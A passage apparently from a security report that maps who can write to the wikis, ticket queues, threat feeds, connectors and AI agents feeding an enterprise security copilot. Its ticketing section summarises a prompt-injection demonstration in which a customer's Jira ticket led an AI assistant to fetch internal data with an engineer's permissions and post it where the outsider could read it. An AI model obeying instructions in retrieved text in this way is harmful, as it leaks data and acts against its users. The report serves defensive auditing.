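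Atlassian argues that Confluence works best when everyone can participate, and that the page history makes it easy to see who changed what and to reverse it. Open editing also lets more people correct outdated procedures, which could mislead a copilot just as badly as planted ones. But an analyst who reads the copilot's answer may never look at the page history, so a bad edit can stand for some time. If the page tells analysts which alerts to close, a few hours may be enough to do harm.

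### ServiceNow knowledge bases

A ServiceNow knowledge base is a collection of articles with shared access rules, which ServiceNow calls user criteria. The four kinds are Can Read, Cannot Read, Can Contribute and Cannot Contribute. Contributors can create, change and retire articles, according to ServiceNow's *Managing access to knowledge bases and knowledge articles*. Someone who matches both Can Contribute and Cannot Contribute is not allowed to contribute, so an administrator can block contractors from contributing even if they belong to a group that may. Confluence doesn't allow this because its permissions are additive.

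If a ServiceNow knowledge base has no user criteria (rules for who can read and contribute), all users can read its articles and all users with a role can contribute. A role is a named set of permissions, and any role is enough, even one unrelated to writing articles. If 140 of the company's 900 employees have a role, all 140 can change the security team's articles.

The system property glide.knowman.block_access_with_no_user_criteria determines whether this default applies. When it is true and nobody has set contribute criteria, only users with special knowledge privileges can contribute. When it is false, all users with at least one role can contribute, and ServiceNow explicitly includes unauthenticated users who meet that condition. ServiceNow's *Restrict knowledge bases access* recommends setting the property to true and rates the risk of not doing so as critical, with a severity score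 of 9.1.

ServiceNow's documentation is inconsistent about the property's default value. *Knowledge Management properties*, updated in January 2025, lists it as true. ServiceNow's *Restrict knowledge bases access [New in Security Center 1.3]*, updated in March 2026, lists it as false. The other security page lists no default, only a fallback value of false. The default may depend on when and how a customer installed the product, so the only reliable way to know the value is to check the customer's own system.

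Some customers did have the unsafe value. In *Potential Misconfiguration of Knowledge Base User Criteria*, Jcarloss posted a ServiceNow warning, dated January 2024, that the property was unset or false on some of a customer's systems, which could let people read articles without logging in. This warning, too, was about reading, although the property also controls who can contribute.

A ServiceNow knowledge base with criteria can be open to much the same writers as one without. Some ServiceNow products install a plugin called Explicit Roles, which gives internal users the role snc_internal. Each knowledge base created after that automatically gets a Can Contribute rule for anyone with snc_internal and at least one other role. An auditor who checks only whether criteria exist would pass such a knowledge base. Knowledge bases that predate the plugin get the rule only if an administrator runs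 a script to add it.

The other property, glide.knowman.apply_article_read_criteria, covers individual articles. Suppose 60 people can contribute to a knowledge base, and one article on handling insider threats has a Can Read rule that admits only eight of them. If the property is false, ServiceNow's stated default, the right to contribute takes precedence and all 60 can read and change the article. If it is true, the article's read rule overrides that right, and the other 52 cannot read or change it.

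The ServiceNow setting mentioned earlier can use an article's read criteria to limit who can edit it. The setting can only remove people from the existing list of contributors, and all 60 can still edit an article that has no read criteria.

Neither property limits people with special privileges. Knowledge administrators can contribute to all knowledge bases except a protected type that requires explicit authorisation. The owner and managers of a knowledge base can always contribute to it. All of these people can also change the criteria that determine who else has access. A ServiceNow diagnostics tool shows a given user's actual access.

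Customers can also assign articles to an ownership group, whose members can change and approve them. By default, a member may approve an article they wrote themselves. A company that relies on approval to check what its copilot reads should turn off self-approval.

### Google shared drives

A shared drive belongs to a team instead of one person, and access depends mainly on a member's role. Viewers can read, Commenters can comment, and Contributors, Content managers and Managers can edit files. Content manager, which also lets people reorganise and delete content, has been the default role for new members since Google (2018) introduced it. Someone who adds a colleague to a drive to let them read one document, and doesn't change the default, also lets them edit files across the whole drive.

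People outside the team don't automatically get edit rights to a Google shared drive, so default access is narrower than on a Public SharePoint site. The member list can still be misleading because an entry can be a group. According to Google's *Manage shared drives as an admin*, a shared drive can have up to 600 entries, including up to 100 groups, with a total of up to 50,000 people. A drive that lists three groups might have more writers than one that lists 300 individuals.

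Managers and Google Workspace administrators can add members to a shared drive and change their roles. According to Google's *How file access works in shared drives*, Contributors can share single files, and Content managers can also share folders. They can share with people who aren't members of the drive, and the member list doesn't include those people.

An administrator can turn off several of these routes. One setting stops members from giving non-members any access to files, another blocks people outside the organisation, and a third prevents Content managers from sharing folders. A fourth setting controls whether a drive's Managers may override these defaults, all of them together. Google notes that in most cases an organisation might want to allow this so that Managers can collaborate with other teams. That makes sense for an ordinary drive, but a drive of incident procedures could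 be an exception.

Changing the default settings affects only new shared drives, so an administrator who tightens them still has to change each existing drive. Customers on Google's Business Starter plan can't restrict sharing in this way, because all the sharing settings on that plan are set to allow.

Blocking external users does not delete the permissions they already have. Suppose a consultant has edit access to a playbook and an administrator then blocks external users. The consultant loses access, but if someone allows external sharing again a year later, perhaps for an unrelated project on the same drive, the consultant can edit the playbook again without a new invitation.

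Moving a folder into a shared drive can also add editors. People with direct edit access to the folder become Content managers of it. Google lets people move folders only if they have Manager access at both the source and the destination, which limits how often this happens by accident. Files keep permissions set on them directly but lose those inherited from their old folder.

For drives that many people need to read, Google suggests a safer arrangement in which all members can view the whole drive and each team can edit its own documents. Granting broad edit access and then reducing it inside a folder generally doesn't work, because a member's access to a folder can't normally be lower than their access to the drive. The exception is a limited-access folder, which a Manager can close to some members. With Google's arrangement, the whole company could read a security team's incident procedures,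 but only the team could change them.

The table gives the documented defaults. For Confluence, ServiceNow and SharePoint, an administrator may already have changed some of them.

| Platform | Default writers | Who can add more |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint, Private team site | Owners and Members, including everyone in the connected Microsoft 365 group | Owners and, by default, Members |
| SharePoint, Public group-connected site | Everyone in the organisation except external users | Owners and, by default, Members |
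| Confluence space | Everyone in the default access group | Space administrators, Managers under the newer roles, and Confluence administrators |
| ServiceNow knowledge base without user criteria | All users with a role, or only those with special privileges if the blocking property is true | Knowledge administrators, and the knowledge base's owner and managers |
| Google shared drive | Members, who join as Content managers unless someone picks another role | Managers and Workspace administrators for the drive, Content managers for folders, Contributors for files |

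## Who can add text to tickets and threat feeds

Ticket queues and threat feeds exist to take in text from elsewhere. A help desk needs to hear from whoever has the problem, and a threat feed is useful because it reports attacks that others saw first. People can often add a record to these sources without edit rights, and in some setups they need only an email address. A wiki, by contrast, mostly holds text that an organisation wrote for its own use, so an auditor can at least start from a list of editors.

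### Opening a ticket

Jira Service Management is Atlassian's version of Jira for help desks. According to Atlassian's *How to Manage Access to Jira Service Management Projects and Requests*, agents have full access to tickets, while people in the Service Desk Team role can view them, add internal comments and attach files. Customers (anyone who asks for help, including employees) can raise tickets, comment on their own and share them with others. Only agents use up a licence, so a company's licence count doesn't show how many people can write to its tickets.

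The rules on who can become a customer differ between editions. In the edition that companies run on their own servers, the most open option lets anyone email the project or raise a request in its web portal, and emailing automatically creates an account for the sender. Atlassian warns in *Managing access to your service project* that with this option "you have no control over who can create an account and raise requests". It strongly recommends accepting requests only from people who already have an account on the Jira site, unless that wouldn't work for the company, for example because it makes free finance software and wants its users to email bug reports.

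In the cloud edition, the answer depends on two settings that different people may control. An administrator of the whole site decides whether customers may create their own accounts, as Atlassian's *Set up and manage help center access* explains. The administrator of each project (Atlassian now also calls it a space) sets that project to Open or Restricted. Based on Atlassian's *How customer account settings impact space permissions*, these people can send tickets by email or through the portal:

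| Site setting | Project set to Open | Project set to Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can create accounts | Anyone on the web, or anyone at the email domains the company allows | Customers whom staff have added to the project |
| Customers can't create accounts | Everyone with an account on the site | Existing customers whom staff have added to the project |

An auditor who sees "Open" in a project's settings therefore has to check the site's settings too to learn who can write to the project. Suppose the 900-employee company sets its security queue to Open so that all employees can report suspicious emails, and the site admits only existing accounts. A year later, another team starts supporting the company's customers from the same Jira site, and an administrator lets customers create accounts. Anyone on the web can now create an account and send text to the security queue, although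 nobody has changed the queue's own settings.

The account setting can't be limited to particular projects. Atlassian suggests restricting accounts to certain email domains, which also applies to the whole site, or putting outside customers on a separate site. Jira ignores customer emails from other domains if accounts are restricted by domain.

According to Atlassian's *Get started with Jira Service Management for admins*, people can still raise tickets in restricted projects from Slack or Microsoft Teams, and Jira automatically invites them to the project when they do. An auditor would need to check who can use the connected chat as well as who is on the project's customer list.

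A site administrator can also let people submit requests through the portal without logging in. The sender has to enter an email address, and Jira creates an account for it. Atlassian mentions a password only for viewing the request afterwards, when the text is already in the queue.

### Adding to somebody else's ticket

A ticket can gain writers after someone opens it. According to Atlassian's *Add request participants through email*, people copied in on the email that creates a ticket become request participants. Participants can comment on the ticket and bring in more participants by sharing it. Depending on the settings, a customer who replies to a notification email can also add people who weren't customers before.

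Copying a mailing list on a ticket can let many more people add text to it. In the self-hosted edition of Jira Service Management, people who aren't participants have been able to comment by email since version 3.5.0. Atlassian's *How to allow non-access users to transition a Service Management request* gives an example in which a customer copies in a distribution list, and a reply from a list member who doesn't use Jira Service Management becomes a comment on the ticket.

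The cloud edition is stricter by default. If someone who isn't a participant sends an email that mentions a ticket's key, such as DESK-101, Jira opens a new ticket. An administrator can have Jira add such emails as comments on the existing ticket instead. According to Atlassian's *Allow external emails to be added as comments on issues*, this covers only people with a customer account, unless the project is Open and customers can create accounts. With those settings, anyone who knows or guesses a valid key can comment, and a key is only a project code followed by a number.

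Jira marks these comments "NOT A REQUEST PARTICIPANT" for anyone who views the ticket or the portal. This helps people who read the ticket, but an analyst who reads a copilot's summary may not see the warning.

According to Atlassian's *How to add the sender of an external email*, people who send such emails can't view the ticket they have added to. A copied list of the ticket's readers would therefore leave them out, as it would the employees who report suspicious emails through a form.

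Indexing only internal comments, which are meant for staff, does not reliably keep out outsiders' text, because customers' comments can also be marked internal. Atlassian's *Comments via emails are added as internal comments on the customer portal* describes how this can happen to comments that customers send by email if a project receives mail through Jira's general mail handler. Atlassian's *External Customers are able to add Internal Comments to tickets* attributes some other cases to a persistent bug in how Jira applies permissions.

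Other companies' software can also write to tickets. If a customer adds another company's automated email address as a participant, messages from that address can arrive as comments. Atlassian warns that someone could misuse this to open accounts on other services in the help desk's name. It advises using a separate domain for the help desk's email and filtering out "no-reply" and similar addresses. The filter would also keep some automated messages out of tickets.

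### Creating a ticket and editing one

Jira separates the right to raise a ticket from the right to change one. According to Atlassian, customers can raise, comment on and share tickets, while working on other people's tickets is for agents. A company could reasonably tell its auditor that only 15 agents can edit the security queue, even if anyone with an email address can add to it.

A copilot's index may not preserve that distinction. Microsoft says its Jira Cloud connector indexes each ticket's title, description, status, project name, assignee, priority, creation date and last-updated date for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Administrators can add custom fields. The two dates can show that a ticket has changed, but not who changed it or which words are new. Microsoft's list doesn't include the person who raised the ticket, though it may be incomplete, since one of Microsoft's sample questions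 is about tasks reported by John.

An outsider's description goes into the index as the ticket's description, just as an agent's would. Any assessment of who can influence the copilot therefore has to include everyone who can create tickets.

How much of an outsider's text gets indexed depends on the connector. Microsoft's connector doesn't index attachments, and its list of indexed content doesn't include comments. Elastic's connector copies both, so a customer can add a long document by attaching it to a two-line ticket, and a participant who never opened a ticket can add text by commenting.

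An outsider who can only create tickets can add a false account of an incident but can't alter the true one. Both may come up in the same search, so the analyst might notice the conflict. An agent who rewrites the original removes that chance. Restricting outsiders to creating tickets helps least when no other record covers the subject, such as a server that went into service last week.

### An outsider's words with an insider's permissions

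A false ticket can mislead an analyst. If the AI assistant can take actions, text in a ticket may also trigger them, because a language model can follow retrieved text as if it were an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), written for the network security company Cato Networks, demonstrates an attack through a support ticket. Posing as an outside customer, the researchers submitted a ticket through Jira Service Management. A support engineer then handled it with an AI assistant connected to Atlassian's MCP server, which lets assistants read and change Atlassian data. The assistant followed instructions in the ticket, using the engineer's permissions. It retrieved internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it without ever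 having direct access to the MCP server.

The demonstration shows that this can happen, but Waizel and colleagues don't report how often it worked or any attack on a real company. Cato sells controls for AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. A web search turned up many service portals that attackers could target, though the researchers give no count.

They also describe, but do not demonstrate, an attack through a queue that is open only to a business partner. Someone who takes over the partner's email account can submit tickets as the partner. A restricted queue can therefore have writers whom the company never approved and has no easy way to discover.

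In its published advice for customers who connect AI assistants to its products, Atlassian acknowledges that models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions, which attackers might hide in places such as documents and web pages. It recommends giving the assistant as little access as it needs, having a person approve any action that changes data, vetting the source of every tool, and logging what the assistant does.

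The advice is sound, and the approval step is directly relevant to the Cato case because the assistant had to write to the ticket to get the data out. These measures limit what an assistant can do after it reads a hostile ticket, but they don't reduce the number of people who can submit one. Even a copilot that can't take any actions can repeat a false statement from a ticket to an analyst.

In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a blog post that reuses Cato's title, the software developer Willison (2025) was unsure whether Atlassian had made or could make any fix. He considers any such connection insecure by design if it combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. He recommends a narrower measure than Atlassian does, which is to have a person confirm any reply an attacker might see before the assistant posts it.

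### Who can publish to a threat feed

An entry in a threat feed usually contains indicators, such as malicious addresses and the fingerprints of harmful files, and some explanation of the attack. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL, 2026) gives the example of a sharing community member who publishes an entry about a campaign against Log4j, a widely used piece of software. The entry has a list of indicators for machines and a written report for people. A copilot could retrieve either, and a dishonest writer has more room to mislead in the report.

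To join Open Threat Exchange (OTX), which the security company LevelBlue runs, a person only has to fill in a form and click a link in a confirmation email. Members can publish entries, called pulses, and can comment on or suggest edits to other members' pulses. LevelBlue's *Open Threat Exchange User Guide* (2024) reports more than 100,000 participants in 140 countries.

Not every OTX contributor can reach a given company's tools. Members automatically get LevelBlue's own pulses but have to subscribe to receive anyone else's. Subscribing to a contributor sends all of that person's pulses to the company's connected security tools, and LevelBlue's own USM Appliance product fetches them every 15 minutes. "Following" a contributor only shows the pulses on the OTX website. An auditor checking a copilot that searches the connected tools should therefore start with the list of subscriptions. A company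 that subscribes to 12 contributors has 12 outside writers in addition to LevelBlue, plus whoever wrote the material those 12 rely on. A contributor may publish a great deal that someone else wrote, because OTX can extract indicators from a web page, an email, a PDF or a log file.

Fewer people seem able to write directly to commercial feeds. Subscribers to Trend Micro's Threat Intelligence Feed, for example, get a token for downloading it, and the setup instructions include no way for them to add entries. However, the instructions don't identify who supplies the content, and this report has no evidence on how vendors compile such feeds. A customer would have to ask how much comes from the vendor's own researchers and how much from other feeds.

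A paid product can contain text written by people who aren't professionals. LevelBlue's USM Anywhere, a security monitoring product, receives raw pulses from OTX once a customer connects an account. Dynatrace offers an extension that stores OTX pulses in its platform. A copilot connected to either product might therefore retrieve text from OTX members, even if nobody listed OTX as a source.

### Communities that vet their members

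Many organisations share threat information through MISP, an open-source platform whose development CIRCL leads. Each entry is called an event. CIRCL runs several installations, called instances, for different communities. According to CIRCL's *MISP*, companies, response teams, trusted security vendors and researchers can ask to join for free, but each organisation needs at least one PGP key for encryption and signatures.

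Threat-sharing communities have different membership rules. ECB documents describe CIISI-EU, a community for European financial institutions in which each member's MISP connects to a central instance that CIRCL provides. The UK's CISP platform had much broader rules. NI Cyber Security Centre's *CISP* invited anyone who worked in a UK organisation and had some responsibility for IT or cyber security.

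A community operator that vets an organisation may not vet every person who writes on its behalf. According to CIRCL's *Administration*, a member organisation's own administrator can create and manage its users. CIRCL's largest community had more than 950 organisations in 2018 (CIRCL, 2018). If each had only one person who could publish, the community would have more than 950 writers, and its operator might not have approved any of them individually.

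In MISP, the default role for new users lets them create events and change any that belong to their organisation, but publishing an event requires a higher role such as Publisher. Synchronisation normally sends only published events to other instances, so the publishing restriction offers less protection to a copilot that reads the instance directly. CIRCL's *Synchronization and Sharing* says that unpublished status is not an access control, so other members of the community may be able to see a draft, depending on its audience and the instance's policy. A connector with the same access could index the draft.

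Accounts without write permission have occasionally been able to write anyway. NIST's *CVE-2026-60124 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw that let people with view-only access to an event, and programs with read-only keys, add to the event or alter it. The developers have fixed the flaw, which CIRCL rated as medium severity. An instance without the update would still let more people and programs write than their roles permit.

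MISP also has sharing groups, which are named sets of organisations that may receive an event. They mainly control who can read the event. A company that accepts only events from a closed sharing group knows which organisations are in it, but still has to find out who can write on behalf of each one. Membership may also change, because an administrator can define a group by a rule, such as all organisations in a certain sector, and rerun it when the directory changes.

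### Following an event from one instance to the next

MISP instances exchange events by push, where the sender starts the transfer, or pull, where the recipient does. For a push from A to B, B issues A a key tied to an account on B that represents A's organisation. B's user list shows one account for A, but events sent through it may come from anyone who can write to A and from other instances that send events to A.

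An event's author chooses how far it can travel. The level can drop each time the event crosses to another organisation's instance:

| Level on the sending instance | Level after a push | Level after a pull |
|---|---|---|
| Your organisation only | Not sent | Unchanged, but only the owning organisation's account can pull it |
| This community only | Not sent | Your organisation only |
| Connected communities | This community only | This community only |
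| All communities | All communities | All communities |

An event marked "Connected communities" soon stops spreading. If instance A pushes it to instance B, B can't push it any further, though instance C can still pull it from B for its own organisation's use. The "All communities" level is never lowered, so an event marked with it can spread through any number of instances. The recipient doesn't choose the level and may know nothing about the author.

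More people can change an event at each instance it reaches. MISP (2022) explains the problem with three imaginary administrators. Alice shares an event with Bob and Eva. Eva changes her copy, removes some valid data and sends the result to Bob. Bob's instance accepts the change because it is indistinguishable from a legitimate update passed along the network. Alice's own copy is safe because MISP blocks remote changes to an event on the instance where it originated.

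Let W₀ be the people who can change an event on the instance where it began, and let Aᵢ be those who can change it on another instance i. The event's effective writers, from the point of view of an organisation that receives it, are

The text in a recipient's copy of a threat feed entry can come from the entry's original writers or from anyone who can edit it on an instance that holds a copy and can pass changes on to the recipient, including the recipient's own instance.

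Suppose a hospital writes an event about a phishing campaign and marks it "All communities". Six people at the hospital can change it. The event goes to a national response centre with four administrators, then to an industry group with five, and then to the 900-employee company, which has two. If these are all different people, the number who can change the event grows from 6 to 17. If the hospital also sent the event to a supplier that exchanges data with the company, the supplier's three administrators bring the total to 20, even though the company first received the event by another route.

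The event keeps the hospital's name throughout, because synchronisation preserves the record of which organisation created it. The company can set its instance to pull only events that the hospital created, or to block organisations it distrusts, but neither filter would exclude a change that an administrator made along the way.

Other members can also attach notes and opinions to an event. In the forthcoming MISP 3.0, administrators can turn synchronisation of notes and opinions on or off separately from events. If the copilot indexes the notes, anyone who can add one can write to the copilot's sources, even if they can't change the event itself.

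MISP's protected mode can reduce the number of possible writers. The creator attaches a list of signing keys to the event, and each instance that passes it on has to sign it. The recipient rejects any update without a valid signature from one of the listed keys. If the hospital lists only the keys for its own instance and the national centre's, the industry group and the supplier can no longer alter the event, which leaves 12 possible writers, including the company's own two administrators. But the industry group can no longer forward the event either, so the company needs a direct connection to the hospital or the centre. The MISP project recommends protected mode only where it is really needed, such as for blocklists that machines apply without a human check.

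The project also argues that sharing communities tend to correct themselves, because members often discover foul play quickly and eject the culprit. This argument is reasonable for organisations with a reputation to protect, but weaker for stolen accounts, whose real owners may not know about the misuse. Discovery also depends on somebody comparing the altered copy with the original.

### Feeds and pages on the web

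MISP can also import feeds from a web address without an account or any agreement with the publisher. CIRCL's *Managing Feeds* describes how an administrator enters the address and chooses what to do with the contents. Whoever controls the file at that address can then add text to the feed. That is normally the publisher's staff, but it could also be someone who breaks into the publisher's website or registers the domain name after the publisher lets it lapse.

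The settings determine how much influence these writers have. Caching a feed creates no events and stores its values only as hashes, short codes that MISP uses to check for matches, so a copilot would find no text from the feed to retrieve. Importing a feed creates events. For plain-text and spreadsheet feeds, the administrator chooses which organisation appears as the events' creator, so the company's own name may end up on a stranger's data. An administrator can also have MISP publish imported events automatically, after which they can spread to other instances without anyone having read them. CIRCL advises leaving that option off while evaluating a feed.

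The publisher can also remove text under some settings. If MISP adds each download to the same event and "Delta merge" is on, it marks anything missing from the latest download as deleted. Someone who controls the feed could remove an indicator that was causing them trouble this way, and the analyst's copilot might then find nothing about it.

Whoever controls a website can also write the text of the ordinary web pages that a crawler such as Elastic's collects. The company that indexes a site usually has no list of the people who can publish there and no right to ask for one.

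## Service accounts, integrations and AI agents that can write

Many of the writers to a security copilot's sources are programs. A script comments on tickets, a migration tool fills a new wiki, and a connector copies the comments and pages into the index. Each program needs an account with permission to write. A permissions report lists that account as one principal, but several people can usually decide what it writes.

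### How software gets access

Microsoft distinguishes between delegated and application permissions. An app with a *delegated permission* acts on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft requires separate authorisation for the app and the user, and the app can perform only the actions allowed for both. An app with an *application permission* runs without a signed-in user, so it can perform every action the app itself is allowed to perform.

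Application permissions suit jobs that run unattended, such as a script that starts at 3 a.m. when nobody is there to sign in, or a backup program that has to reach files belonging to many people. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* calls delegated access a poor choice for automation and advises developers to consider application-only access instead, so unattended programs tend to get the broader kind of permission.

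A permission's name doesn't show whether it is a delegated or an application permission. Microsoft's reference lists one of each in Microsoft Graph under the name Sites.ReadWrite.All. Suppose a company has 300 SharePoint sites and an analyst can edit 12 of them. The delegated version lets an app that the analyst signs in to edit documents on those 12 sites, while the application version lets an app create, change and delete documents on all 300. An administrator has to approve the application version, but employees can approve the delegated one for themselves unless the company has turned off user consent.

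An application permission can also be much broader than the task requires. In an example from Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access*, an employee writes a script that emails a team whenever a new document appears in a folder. The script needs the Mail.Send permission, which lets it send mail as any user. If the company's security queue accepts tickets by email, the script could open a ticket in the name of any employee. An administrator can limit such an app to particular mailboxes, but this doesn't happen automatically.

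Atlassian's products also accept API tokens, which scripts can use in place of a password. Tokens last a year by default and can't last longer. Atlassian used to issue tokens without an expiry date, and the last of those should have expired in May 2026. Anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires or somebody revokes it. They don't need to pass two-step verification, because tokens exist partly to let scripts work without it.

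Scopes limit what a token can do. They are optional for personal tokens but required for service account tokens. According to Atlassian's *Manage API tokens for service accounts*, the account also needs the same permissions as a human user, so a token with a scope for writing to Jira still can't edit a project that is closed to its account. But if a request triggers an add-on built on Atlassian's Forge platform, the add-on acts with its own permissions, whatever the token's scopes are.

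### One site at a time

Many apps need access to only one SharePoint site, for example to update a list there. Practical 365's *Restrict App Access to SharePoint Online Sites* recommends the Sites.Selected permission for them. Once an administrator approves Sites.ReadWrite.All as an application permission, the app can write to every site. With Sites.Selected, the app has no access until someone also assigns it a role (read, write, owner or full control) on each site it needs.

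Microsoft has since added versions for single lists, folders and files. A script that updates an on-call rota could have write access to the rota but not to the incident procedures next to it. Such a narrow grant stops the item from inheriting the site's permissions, as sharing a single file does.

The Sites.Selected permission narrows an app's access but makes that access harder to see. Microsoft Entra ID, the directory where a company keeps its user and app accounts, would show the same permission for an app that can read one site and an app with full control of forty. Each app's role is recorded on the sites themselves, so a reviewer has to check each indexed site to find out which apps have a role there.

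Roles above "write" deserve a closer look in that review. An app with the owner or full control role on a site can manage permissions on the lists and files inside it, including granting access to other apps that have the right kind of approval. Site-level grants have to be made through an app with Sites.FullControl.All, so a company that has restricted all its other apps may still have one administrative tool that can write to every site.

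### Credential, code and input

A person can write through a program's account by using its credential, changing its code or supplying its input. Someone with the credential can write whatever and wherever the account's permissions allow. Someone who changes the code can do much the same once the program next runs. Someone who only supplies input can add text only where the program normally writes it, in the program's format.

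Microsoft explains that an app can sign in to Entra with an identifier and a secret, with no user involved. People who can read the secret in a configuration file, a script or a password vault can use it to act as the app. Microsoft warns that anyone with the Application Administrator role can also do this, by adding a new credential to the app. The role doesn't allow its holders to approve application permissions for Microsoft Graph, but they can act as an app that already has them. They also don't become owners of the apps they create, so a list of an app's owners can leave them out.

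Microsoft also describes a longer route. An Authentication Administrator can reset the passwords of ordinary users and some administrators. If one of them owns an app, the Authentication Administrator can sign in as the owner, add a credential and then act as the app. For example, a ticketing script might have two owners, both ordinary users, at a company with three Application Administrators and five Authentication Administrators. If these are all different people, ten people can write through the script's account, not counting anyone else who can edit the script.

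Most of those ten would never do it, and a password reset is likely to alert the owner. The ten matter mainly because an intruder who takes over any of their accounts gets the same power.

### A connector

A connector copies text in one direction, so it only has to read the source and write to the index. Practical 365's *Extending SharePoint Enterprise Search with Microsoft Graph Connectors* lists three permissions that a custom connector for Microsoft 365 needs: to create and manage a connection, to add items to that connection, and to read the outside system. These permissions don't let it edit a ticket or a wiki page.

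Anyone who controls a connector can change the copy of every document it indexes for the copilot, even if the connector's account on the source is read-only. The copilot retrieves passages from the index, where, according to Microsoft, the connector can add, replace and delete items and set who may view each one. An intruder with the connector's credential could therefore show an altered copy of a ticket to the whole organisation. Someone who reviews only the permissions on the source may leave the connector off the list of writers.

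Which connections an app can write to depends on the ending of its permission's name. Microsoft (2021) introduced a version ending in "OwnedBy", which covers only connections that the app created or has explicit authorisation to use. The version ending in "All" covers every connection in the organisation, so an app installed to index canteen menus could overwrite the indexed security tickets. A single connection can also have several authorised apps, so its settings are worth checking even if staff remember setting up only one.

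The SharePoint permission Sites.Selected limits which documents an intruder could steal through a compromised app, but not what the app can write to the search index. The Microsoft engineers who built the pipeline for very sensitive files used it for the app that reads SharePoint, and they point out that it limits the damage if someone compromises the app. The same app also writes the text and the lists of permitted readers into the index.

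The people who can write to the index through a connector include everyone who can read its index credential, the administrators of the machine it runs on, the developers who maintain it, and the Entra administrators who could act as it. They also include the vendor's developers, if the vendor supplies automatic updates, and anyone who can write to the source, since the connector is designed to copy what they write.

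### An automation that posts alert summaries

Microsoft Sentinel is a security monitoring product that groups alerts into incidents. Customers can automate their response with playbooks, which are workflows built in Azure Logic Apps. A playbook might collect the details of a new alert, write a short summary and add it to the incident as a comment. Microsoft says the playbook's account needs the Sentinel Responder or Contributor role to do this.

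The people who can write through such a playbook are spread over several roles:

- **Playbook editors.** Microsoft's table of roles shows that a Logic App Contributor can create and edit playbooks but can't manage incidents. Someone with no right to comment on an incident can therefore rewrite the playbook that does. A Playbook Operator can only run it.
- **Rule authors.** Sentinel Contributors can change the rules that decide which events raise an alert, and so what the playbook has to summarise.
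- **Whoever sets off the alert.** A summary may repeat a file name, an account name or the subject line of an email. An intruder may have chosen all of these.

Microsoft notes that if the playbook signs in with an employee's account, its comments look as if the employee wrote them. An analyst may then trust a comment because it has a senior colleague's name on it, although the text came from a template and an attacker's file name. A separate app account avoids this confusion, but it has a credential that other people could use. Microsoft's other option is a managed identity, which gives the permissions directly to the playbook. This leaves no separate secret for someone to copy, so it should reduce the number of people who can write through the account. The playbook's editors can still change what it writes, and an attacker can still get text into its comments through a file name.

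### A backup or migration tool

A backup program needs read access to everything it protects and write access to restore it. Tools that manage a whole Microsoft environment can request broad permissions. Quest's *Azure Active Directory Graph* lists application permissions that include full control of all SharePoint site collections and the ability to invite guest users. A tool with that much access can write to every SharePoint site the copilot indexes, including a site for incident procedures that only six named people are meant to edit.

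Anyone who can start a restore from a backup tool is a writer, and can change the copilot's answers without meaning any harm. If an editor removes a false page on Wednesday and a colleague then restores Tuesday's copy of the site, the page comes back. People who can alter the stored copies are writers too, since the next restore would carry their changes into the live site. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers, some of its staff may also be able to start restores or alter copies, and a customer would have to ask how many.

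A migration tool copies in text written by the old system's users. When a company moves fifteen years of wiki pages to SharePoint, some of that text comes from people who left long ago and never had an account on the new site, so they don't appear in its member list. The old wiki's administrators, and anyone who could edit the export file before it was imported, could also have changed the text.

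Migrations suit narrow access because the sites involved are usually known beforehand. Quest publishes instructions for using its migration product, On Demand Migration, with the Sites.Selected permission. An administrator looks up the site and adds the tool's app to it. After the migration, the customer can remove that grant, or withdraw its approval of the permission in Entra, which cuts the app off from every site it reached that way. A forgotten migration account with tenant-wide access, by contrast, can still write to every site after the migration is over.

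### AI agents that edit Jira and Confluence

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through other software. Atlassian's Rovo MCP server, which newer documentation calls the Atlassian MCP server, lets agents from other companies work in Jira and Confluence. Atlassian names ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor among the compatible tools. An employee who connects one to an Atlassian account can ask it to turn a draft into a Confluence page or create a set of linked Jira tickets.

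According to Atlassian's *Supported tools*, an agent can create and edit Jira tickets, comment on them and attach files. It can submit customer requests in Jira Service Management. In Confluence, it can create a page, replace the whole text of an existing page or restore an old version. It can also replace a page's permissions, so an agent working for someone with enough rights could remove the restriction that protects an incident procedure and then edit the procedure. Deleting Jira tickets and changing project settings are off by default.

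One Confluence tool only suggests edits, which people can accept or discard. It would be sensible to restrict agents that work on security procedures to this tool, but administrators can't allow it by itself. They grant access to tools in groups, and its group also includes tools that rewrite pages and change permissions.

Most users connect an agent through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The agent then has that user's rights. According to Atlassian, an organisation can also let agents connect with API tokens, but an administrator must enable this option first. The token can belong to a person or to a service account. Microsoft recommends a token for its Azure SRE Agent because setup then doesn't require an interactive sign-in.

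An agent that uses a service account's token has that account's rights, which may be wider than those of the person instructing it. Suppose a company connects an operations agent through a service account that can edit the runbook, and lets 80 engineers chat with it. All 80 may be able to change the runbook by asking the agent, even if only six can edit it directly. Atlassian's *Configure authentication via API token* states that tokens aren't tied to one Atlassian site, so the same agent could write to several.

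### Logs and restrictions

Each time an agent uses a tool through the server, Atlassian records the tool, the action and the user in the organisation's audit log. These entries are available on every pricing tier. An investigator can use them to see that an agent edited a page for a particular analyst. Atlassian doesn't mention recording what the agent read beforehand, which the investigator would need to find out whose words ended up on the page.

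When an agent uses an API token, the log shows only the account that owns the token. If one of the 80 engineers asked the agent for a bad edit, the log would show the service account, and the company would need the agent's own records to identify the engineer. A separate log entry, which requires the paid Guard Standard plan, shows who first authorised the server through OAuth. It doesn't show users who connect later, so the company can't use it to list employees with agents.

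The most direct way to restrict agents is to block them from writing. According to Atlassian, administrators can allow or block reading, writing and searching for each Atlassian app, and changes take effect immediately. A company could let agents write to Jira but only read Confluence. If an administrator allows writing and turns on the option for future additions, any new write permissions also become available to agents without a review.

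Administrators can also restrict which AI tools connect. Atlassian allows a list of its partners' tools by default. Customers can block this list only as a whole, but they can add other tools by web domain. Atlassian notes that these controls don't apply to access through API tokens, which is limited by the token's scopes and any restrictions by network address.

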